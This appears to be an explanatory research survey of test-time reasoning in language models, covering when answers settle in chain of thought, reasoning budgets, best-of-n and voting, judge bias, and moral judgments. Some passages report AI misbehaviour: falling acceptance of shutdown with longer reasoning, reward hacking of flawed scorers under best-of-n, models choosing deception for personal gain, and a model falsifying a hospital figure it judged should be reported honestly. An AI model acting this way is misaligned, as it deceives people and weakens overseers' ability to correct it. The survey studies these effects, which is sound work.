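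After the boundary, the chains contain many sentences that express doubt or recheck the work, but the forced answer hardly ever changes. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the answer has settled and end the reasoning there. The typical saving was 6 to 55 percent of the tokens, depending on the model and task.

The most detailed accuracy results are for gpt-oss-20b, where the savings were smaller. On MATH-500, the model kept 89 percent of its full accuracy when the probe saved 39 percent of the tokens, and 98 percent when it saved 26 percent. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent even though the probe saved only 6 percent of the tokens.

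### How much the later text matters

Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in chains written by gpt-oss-20b. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs. When they cut the chain at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in only 61 percent. This suggests that the answer depends mostly on the earlier text. But the later text can still affect it, since changing half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28 percent of runs.

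The comparison may also exaggerate the importance of the earlier reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models school math problems with correct worked solutions, but replaced the last line with a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B adopted the wrong answer in all 200 cases. Phi-4, which has twice as many parameters, did so 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1 percent of the time. In another version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B adopted the wrong answer 59 percent of the time when it came last, but 2 percent of the time when it came before the question.

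A model that relies on the last stated answer will be sensitive to any change in that answer, even if changes in the reasoning don't affect it. The model may often first write its answer in the sentence at the commitment boundary. If so, changing the numbers up to that point can change the answer directly, and some of the damage that Scalena and colleagues found would be unrelated to the reasoning.

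### Letting the model finish

Resampling and forced answers give different results. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (2026), Wang and Zhu took the first 10 percent of a chain and had the model complete it eight times. Qwen3-32B, in its thinking mode, reached the right answer in at least six of the eight completions on 70 percent of the MATH-500 problems. An answer forced at the same point was right on only 34 percent.

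For example, Wang and Zhu asked a model for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight continuations reached the right answer, −50, but when forced to answer, the model gave 50. They conclude that a model has the answer before it can output it.

A simpler explanation is that the model worked out the answers while continuing the chain. It solves 82 percent of these problems from scratch, so a success rate in this range after 10 percent of the chain does not show that it already had the answer. At the same point, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B recovered the right answer on about 92 percent of the problems, compared with its ordinary accuracy of 96 percent.

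Wang and Zhu also report that on harder problems the answer becomes recoverable later in the chain, after 13 percent of it at the easiest level and 63 percent at the hardest. The same explanation could account for part of this difference, because a model that nearly always solves a problem will pass their test at the earliest point they check, whether or not it has settled on an answer.

### Small models on school problems

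Garcia also stopped two small models after each step of their own solutions to 200 school math problems and forced them to answer. The table shows how often those answers were correct.

| Stopped after | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| Full solution | 56% | 49% |

Each model had the right answer after the first step on only about 4 percent of the problems it eventually solved. The larger model scored lower than the smaller one even with a full solution, so the test format may have lowered its score.

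These results conflict less with the commitment boundary than they seem to. A short solution to a school problem usually ends when it reaches the answer, so the answer settles near the end. A reasoning model may reach its answer at a similar point and then write pages of checking. If it settles after 300 tokens and writes 900 more, the boundary falls at 25 percent of the chain. Without the checking, the boundary would fall at 100 percent.

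How much a forced answer helps also depends on the task. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3.5-4B after about 4,000 tokens, almost always before it had finished, and forced it to answer. This raised its accuracy by 56 points on graduate-level science questions but by only 9 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Some of the gap comes from guessing, which is easier on the multiple-choice science questions than on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. Even so, the model had usually reasoned enough to answer the science questions but not the AIME problems.

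The task, the model and the choice of which chains to include therefore probably explain most of the difference. To confirm this, researchers would have to run the same stopping test on both kinds of model with the same problems.

### Forks in the road

A model can be very confident in an early choice it had no good reason to make. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to find a path to a target through a graph that splits in two at the start. Nothing at the fork shows which branch is right. A program could find out by searching both branches, but the training examples showed only the successful path.

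As training continued, the models became more confident at the fork, including when they took the wrong branch. They succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed rose and then fell. When the researchers wrote the example solutions backwards, from the target to the start, there was no fork to guess at. Both models then quickly became almost perfect and stayed that way.

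Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with school math problems. They trained models on equal numbers of solutions in ordinary language and in code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the models learned to strongly prefer one kind for each new problem, and their success over many attempts eventually fell sharply. Models trained with both kinds for each problem kept using both, and their success was much more stable.

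These experiments concern training data, not when to stop a chain, but they suggest that a high probability on an early token may reflect habits from training. If so, rerunning the model will rarely reveal the alternative, and taking a majority vote over many answers would help less.

### Repairing a failed proof

The starting point can matter even when a model has many chances to correct its work. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, studied models that repair failed proofs using error messages from the proof assistant Lean. They ran the repair process five times from each of several failed proofs of the same theorem, with up to 32 rounds per run.

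The number of rounds varied more between starting attempts (average standard deviation 3.36) than between reruns of the same attempt (2.41). Some starting attempts failed in every run. The difference in variation is modest and was reversed for two of the nine theorems, but it suggests that a prover should use part of its budget for new starting attempts.

Revising a proof does not always improve it. Liu and colleagues built a system in which a language model compares each revision with the best version so far and keeps the more promising one. The system rejected about half the revisions, even in searches that ended in a proof. If several revisions in a row fail to improve the proof, the system starts again, much as Vampire can restart a search that is taking too long.

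### Setting the length of the reasoning

Developers can control the length of a chain by asking for a certain amount of thinking in the prompt, choosing an effort level or setting a maximum number of tokens. They can also cut the chain off and force an answer, or lengthen it by deleting the answer and adding a word such as "Wait".

More reasoning helps on many tasks. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B solved 9 percent of AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 34 percent with 16,000, 65 percent with 32,000 and 79 percent with 64,000. At the 8,000-token limit, the model ran out of tokens on 95 percent of the problems, so much of the improvement came from letting it finish.

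Training can make a model unable to benefit from a larger budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, rewarding correct answers and giving nothing for chains that hit the limit without an answer. The trained model scored 35 points higher than the original on AIME at that limit, but 30 points lower when both could use 64,000 tokens. At the higher limit, it used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the original. Adding "Wait" up to four times made it write more but did not improve its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit.

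As with Vampire's limited resource strategy, the budget changed the search itself. A Vampire user can run the prover again with a longer limit, but the language model keeps the behavior it learned in training. The trained model's losses varied by task, and at the highest budget it lost only about 9 points on science questions and coding problems.

A requested budget is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model does. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) sent requests to several models through the same service and recorded how many reasoning tokens they used on average.

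| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude kept to the limits but never came close to the larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits and kept reasoning even when Kraishan set the limit to zero. The service converted the limits for GPT-5.1 into an effort level, so all three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. An experimenter who recorded only the requested limits might conclude that an eightfold increase in GPT-5.1's thinking had no effect, when its thinking had not increased.

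### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models might do worse with more reasoning. In the controlled version of the experiment, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model choose how much to reason, collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

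The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant details. When the details were statements about probability, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with little reasoning to between 85 and 90 percent with more. With five such distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest natural responses to 30 percent in its longest. When the distractions were pieces of computer code, Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80 percent in the controlled version, DeepSeek-R1 stayed about the same and OpenAI's o3 improved. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

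Other questions resembled famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the model only had to say how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again did worse with more reasoning, often because they recognised the famous puzzle and tried to apply its usual solution. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

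A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which seemed plausible but were weaker predictors. The effect varied between models and largely disappeared when they were given examples of other students and their grades.

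On logic puzzles that require matching people with their properties, longer natural responses were less accurate in all three models. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a model that takes a wrong turn may write more as it tries to resolve the resulting contradictions. In the controlled version, which avoids this problem, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning grew longer, while DeepSeek-R1 got worse.

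Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As the models reasoned more, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3. Most models showed little or no clear trend on the other safety questions.

All these models are from 2025, and Gema and colleagues chose the tasks to expose weaknesses. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. The study shows that more reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

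### Locking in the first idea

One proposed explanation is that a model commits to an idea early and spends the rest of the chain supporting it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this "hypothesis lock-in". In their model, the reasoner draws a first hypothesis at random, and everything it writes afterwards depends on it. Supporting text makes further support more likely, so the reasoner grows more confident, but its chance of being right stays the same because the first draw has already fixed the answer.

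Suppose the first hypothesis is right 60 percent of the time, and confidence rises from 70 to 95 percent as the chain gets longer. The reasoner's overconfidence then grows from 10 to 35 percentage points, even though its answers stay the same. More computation would make its errors harder for a user to recognise.

The experiment that accompanies this model does not support it well. Under pure lock-in, more reasoning would leave accuracy unchanged and increase overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, 47 trick questions and asked for four amounts of reasoning. Between no reasoning and the largest amount, accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent and overconfidence fell from 49 to 25 points.

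They also report an average calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This average cannot be smaller than the overall gap, because opposite errors in different groups cancel only in the overall gap. Yet for answers given without reasoning, they report a calibration error of about 4 points and an overall gap of 49. If both figures describe the same answers, at least one must be wrong. Only 42 percent of the responses they collected, which included some from a larger model, were usable.

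Other evidence suggests that lock-in is at most part of the explanation. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained were confident after taking the wrong branch, as the theory predicts. But gpt-oss-20b often abandoned a confident guess before reaching its final answer, which could not happen under strict lock-in.

### Anchoring and longer deliberation

Kraishan tested whether more reasoning makes language models less susceptible to biases known from human psychology. The test used 30 short business scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in something that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. Each of seven models answered every version ten times at each budget tested.

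In the anchoring scenarios, the models' answers moved towards the irrelevant number by an average of 16 percent of the scale. Anchoring did not decrease reliably as the models used more reasoning tokens. It should have decreased if it came from stopping an adjustment early to save effort, as Lieder and colleagues propose for people. Reasoning models were also no less biased overall than similar models that answered without reasoning.

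Describing the same options as gains or losses strongly affected the models' choices, but in the opposite direction from the one usually found in people, so the models were not simply copying human biases. Three other biases were also reversed in every model, though five scenarios were too few to establish this reliably.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most about 800 tokens of reasoning on any scenario, and no model averaged more than about 3,400, so much longer reasoning might still reduce anchoring.

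Kraishan also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average, and with so few scenarios the result could be due to chance.

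## Drawing many answers and choosing one

A model that writes one chain of thought gives whatever answer that chain reaches. If it writes many independent chains for the same question, an unlucky early step in one of them matters less, but the system then needs an answer rule to choose one answer. Three rules are common. One accepts any answer that passes a checker, such as a proof assistant or a set of software tests. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer. Best-of-n scores all n answers, usually with a second model trained to predict quality, and returns the highest-scoring one.

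### One model, several conclusions

If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that n independent samples are all wrong is (1 − p)^n. A perfect checker therefore finds a right answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1 percent, that is 63 percent for 100 samples and 99 percent for 500.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one sample each and 56 percent with 250. If each sample had had a 15.9 percent chance of solving any given problem, 250 samples would have solved nearly all of them. The chances must therefore have differed a lot between problems, and for many they were close to zero.

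The other two rules can go wrong even when the right answer is among the samples. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60 percent of its samples, B in 39 percent and C in 1 percent. The scoring model gives A a score of 0.6, B 0.7 and C 0.9, but C is wrong and its score is too high.

| Samples | Majority vote returns A | Best-of-n returns A | Best-of-n returns B | Best-of-n returns C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
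| 1 | 60% | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 5 | 69% | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| 100 | 98% | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 100% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Best-of-n returns C whenever any sample is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. A checker has the same chance of finding a right answer that is equally rare. If B is the right answer, best-of-n does best with eight samples, returning B 91 percent of the time. Every row uses the same model, so whether it "concludes" A, B or C depends only on the budget and the answer rule.

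### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Researchers usually measure the change that best-of-n makes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(Q(y)/P(y)) over answers y drawn from the new distribution Q, where P is the original one. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the standard expression follows in four steps:

1. Rank the possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the model's samples that score lower than a given answer. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
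2. Best-of-n takes the largest of n such numbers. The largest is below u only if all n are, which has probability u^n, so its density is nu^(n−1).
3. The original density is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is the average of ln(nu^(n−1)), or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u.
4. Under the new density, ln u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which many papers had treated as always exact, is only an upper bound. The expression's derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score and that each answer is very improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the expression is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1, which makes repeated samples unlikely. For a model that outputs only heads or tails, with equal probability,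 the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large n is. In the example with A, B and C, the expression gives 5.2 for 500 samples, while the true value is 4.5.

The divergence grows slowly, from 5.9 at n = 1,000 to 10 at n = 60,000. Because the density in step 2 never exceeds n, best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. An error that the model makes 1 percent of the time can therefore reach at most 5 percent with five samples, but with 100 samples the limit is 100 percent, which gives no protection.

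### When more samples make the answer worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers selected by a flawed score changes as n, the number of answers drawn, grows. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large scoring model in place of human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. When they selected answers with the smaller models, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell as n increased.

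The curve closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the scoring model. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at about 147 samples, but quality would not fall back to where it started until about 24 million. Larger scoring models and more training data generally gave better results.

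If an answer's true quality and the random error in its score are independent and normally distributed, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set lowers quality only if the errors are worst among the highest-scoring answers.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ₁ for right answers and μ₂ for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

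n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

With a difference of 1 between the means and σ₁ = 1, this is about 3,000 samples if σ₂ = 1.25, but about 7 if σ₂ = 1.5. A small increase in how much the wrong answers vary can therefore make a safe budget harmful.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a pattern that eventually makes best-of-n fail. They also built a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. It fits two normal curves to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops once n exceeds the estimated n*. With a scoring model especially prone to this failure, the rule saved computation and raised accuracy where more samples would have done harm.

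### Rules that resist a flawed score

A developer who can measure true quality on some examples can also choose n directly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average true quality of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, so any peak the developer finds is the only one. But the best n can differ between prompts, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it may be impossible to know the best n for each prompt.

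Another approach, soft best-of-n, relies less on the top score. It draws one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly to favour high scores. In the example with A, B and C, if B is right, this rule returns B at most 57 percent of the time with unlimited samples. Best-of-n returns B 91 percent of the time with eight samples, but never with unlimited samples.

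Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of best-of-n to n controlling both how many good answers the system finds and how hard it selects among them. In their alternative, a separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become. The system then accepts each sample with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. Drawing more samples only brings the result closer to a fixed target distribution, so quality cannot fall below a guaranteed level, though that level depends on choosing the limit well. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy eventually declined under best-of-n as more samples were drawn, but not under this method.

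*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of atypical answers, because the scoring model is least reliable on them. On GSM8K, this method kept improving as n grew, while ordinary best-of-n improved and then declined. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same decline in models that control robots. But with 75 candidate actions, soft best-of-n helped only modestly, and no single λ was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

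Better scoring models postpone the decline, but improvement is slow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the peak gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40 percent.

### Why voting can get worse

Majority voting doesn't require scoring the answers, but as the number of samples grows, it converges on the model's most frequent answer, even if that answer is wrong. The right answer wins the vote only if it is more common than every other answer, whereas a perfect checker can pick it out if it appears just once.

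Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 to check the same factual claims many times. For one claim, 67 percent of its answers were right. For another, 34 percent were right and 56 percent gave the same wrong answer. A system that draws enough answers and chooses the most common one will almost always get the first claim right and the second wrong.

A test that mixes easy and hard questions can show accuracy rising and then falling. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and 60 percent of the questions are easy. The model is right 85 percent of the time on the easy questions and 40 percent of the time on the hard ones.

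| Samples per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

Accuracy on the easy questions gets almost all of its improvement from the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* gives a formula for the best number of votes in this kind of mixture, which here is about five. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that with more levels of difficulty, accuracy can change direction infinitely often. But accuracy under majority voting generally increases with the number of samples, according to *Best-of-∞* (2025).

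Voting among many sampled answers can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34 to 37 percent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 percent for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

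Agreement among the samples did not reliably show when to trust the vote. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 29 percent of the time. Weighting votes by the model's confidence does not seem to solve the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tried seven such methods in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none clearly beat plain voting.

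A better way of choosing than majority vote can't help when none of the drawn answers is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models each answer 150 competition mathematics problems, 16 times per problem. The majority vote was right 78 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 percent of the time.

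Ma and Zhang also generated eight more responses and changed the answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

Voting matters less for stronger models because their samples vary less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 97 percent of questions from the US law school admission test. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer every time.

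### Stopping at the first answer that passes

If a system draws all n samples and breaks ties by a fixed rule, the order of the samples does not change the answer under any of the three rules. But many systems that use a checker stop at the first sample that passes. With a perfect checker, stopping early saves time and does no harm, just as a theorem prover can safely stop at its first proof.

A checker that sometimes passes wrong answers can let through many errors, especially when the model is rarely right. Suppose it passes every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of samples are right and pass, while 4.5 percent are wrong and pass, so 31 percent of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, 83 percent of accepted answers are wrong. Allowing more samples makes the system more likely to accept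 an answer but does not change these percentages. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the general point that more computation cannot separate the wrong answers that pass from the right ones.

The checker's error rate can change, so a developer needs to measure it more than once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. It also found that adding more language-model judges can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

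The order of samples can also affect a vote when answers tie. With two samples, a vote that breaks ties in favour of the first always returns the first answer, so the second sample never changes the result. With many samples, ties are rare. Bahuguna found that breaking them alphabetically rather than at random changed accuracy only in the third decimal place.

### Judges that favour a position

Some systems select an answer by having a language model compare two at a time, but the model's choice can depend on which answer comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24 percent of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from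 random choice.

Other measurements of position bias are much lower. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each position's share of wins was from 50 percent. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested as judges.

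Part of the disagreement comes from how position bias is measured. A judge that favours the first position on half the close pairs and the second on the other half has no overall bias, but many of its verdicts still reverse when the answers swap places. The answers being compared also matter, since position has the most influence when they are similar in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from an even split by only 4 points in *Reliability without Validity*. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders only once. A developer therefore needs to test a judge on the kind of comparison it will make.

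The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this improved Gemini Flash's results by 4.7 percentage points, but three other models gained 3 points or less, too little to distinguish from chance. Using both orders also doubles the number of judgments and can leave many pairs undecided. Claude's verdicts, for example, became ties on 33 percent of pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's internal activity in one order, whether its verdict would change in the other. A system could use such a probe to run the second judgment only on pairs whose verdicts seem likely to change.

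### Brackets that decide the winner

With 100 candidates, comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 99. If the judge is consistent, the best candidate wins a knockout wherever it starts. But suppose the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If X and Y meet first, X wins that match but loses to Z, so Z wins the tournament. If Y and Z meet first, X wins the tournament, and if Z and X meet first, Y does. Whichever candidate skips the first match wins, so whoever draws up the bracket chooses the winner.

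Even without such cycles, random errors can eliminate the best candidate. If it wins each match with probability 80 percent, it wins a tournament of 8 candidates 51 percent of the time and one of 64 only 26 percent of the time. Adding candidates can therefore make the system less likely to select the best one. Position bias can also affect which candidate wins. If the candidate higher in the bracket always appears first, a judge that always chose the first position would give the win to whichever candidate started at the top.

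*SEAL* (2026) compared rankings from knockout tournaments with rankings from judging every pair, on four sets of tasks. For an ordinary bracket, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.93. When a first assessment that took little computation placed the likely strongest candidates far apart, as tennis tournaments do, the correlation ranged from 0.83 to 1.00.

Another remedy is to drop the bracket. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with four others chosen at random and shows each pair in random order. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength s and sets the probability that i beats j to 1/(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)). An early loss lowers a candidate's estimated strength but does not eliminate it. If the system compares X, Y and Z with each other once, each has one win and one loss, so all three receive the same strength. A bracket would pick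 one of them as the winner, but the tie correctly reflects the judge's inconsistent preferences.

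## Moral judgments and harmful choices by language models

Search order and computing budget can affect what a language model recommends or does, as well as its factual answers. This matters for alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts as its designers and users intend. A developer who has seen a model refuse to deceive someone after a page of reasoning would want to know whether it would also refuse after only one sentence.

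### Verdicts with and without reasoning

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models for verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, with their reasoning modes on and then off (or at the minimum setting for Gemini). Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict.

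| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The amount of reasoning varied 80-fold across models, so the table can't show which model has the most stable verdicts. Claude might have changed its verdicts more often if it had reasoned for 2,639 tokens instead of 33.

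When answering without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Reasoning changed 4 of the roughly 395 verdicts on these scenarios, or 1 percent. Philosophers also dispute most of the other 21 scenarios, such as whether to torture a suspect to find a bomb. Reasoning changed 21 of the about 105 verdicts on those 21 scenarios, or 20 percent.

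Reasoning also seemed to bring the models closer together on the disputed scenarios. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, the average number that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But this was one of about 20 comparisons, and Madur notes that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for that. Part of the rise may also be due to chance, because a scenario could count as disputed just because one model happened to give an unusual verdict without reasoning. That model would probably return to its usual verdict on the next attempt, with or without reasoning.

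Models' verdicts on everyday conflicts were also most likely to change in the least clear cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unedited post again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Verdicts were more likely to change after an edit if the model had judged the post less consistently in repeated runs.

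The form of the request had a larger effect. When the researchers moved the instructions or asked for an explanation before the verdict, the verdicts under these structured prompts agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. A model that must give its verdict first cannot reason in writing beforehand, but this figure does not separate that effect from the effect of moving the instructions. The test also used equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the least stable, "no one at fault", so verdicts on ordinary posts would probably change less often.

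The order of the options can also affect a model's moral judgments. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse and presented every pair in both orders to reduce position bias. It notes that order also shifts people's moral judgments, and that no one has settled whether the effect is larger in models.

### Longer reasoning and honesty

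Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, studied choices in which being honest means giving something up. In one scenario, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they had to choose immediately. They were more honest when they reasoned first, and honesty generally increased with the length of the reasoning.

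The reasoning did not seem to work by building a case for honesty. The researchers removed the conclusions from some chains of thought and asked another model to predict each decision. It correctly predicted 97 percent of the honest decisions but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones, about the same as guessing. Many chains just listed the advantages and disadvantages of both options.

Yuan and colleagues propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, generating a new chain of reasoning or adding noise to the model's internal activity reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. When they made the model answer after every sentence, it kept honest answers for longer than deceptive ones.

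A simple calculation shows how this could make longer reasoning more honest. Suppose each new sentence has an 18 percent chance of turning a deceptive leaning into an honest one, and a 2 percent chance of doing the reverse. If 80 percent of reasoning chains start out honest, 86 percent will be honest after four sentences and almost 90 percent after sixteen. The extra sentences help only by giving the language model more chances to leave the less stable answer, whereas a longer proof search helps by reaching proofs that a shorter one would miss.

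It is hard to predict which decisions reasoning will improve. Among scenarios where reasoning moved at least one of two models from deception to honesty, it moved both only about 17 percent of the time on average.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Those with extended reasoning came closer to average human preferences, especially among smaller models. Designers may not want models to match these preferences, however, because some are based on social status and physical fitness.

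### Acting against a stated judgment

A model can also judge an action wrong and then choose it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana, a hospital administrator, has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

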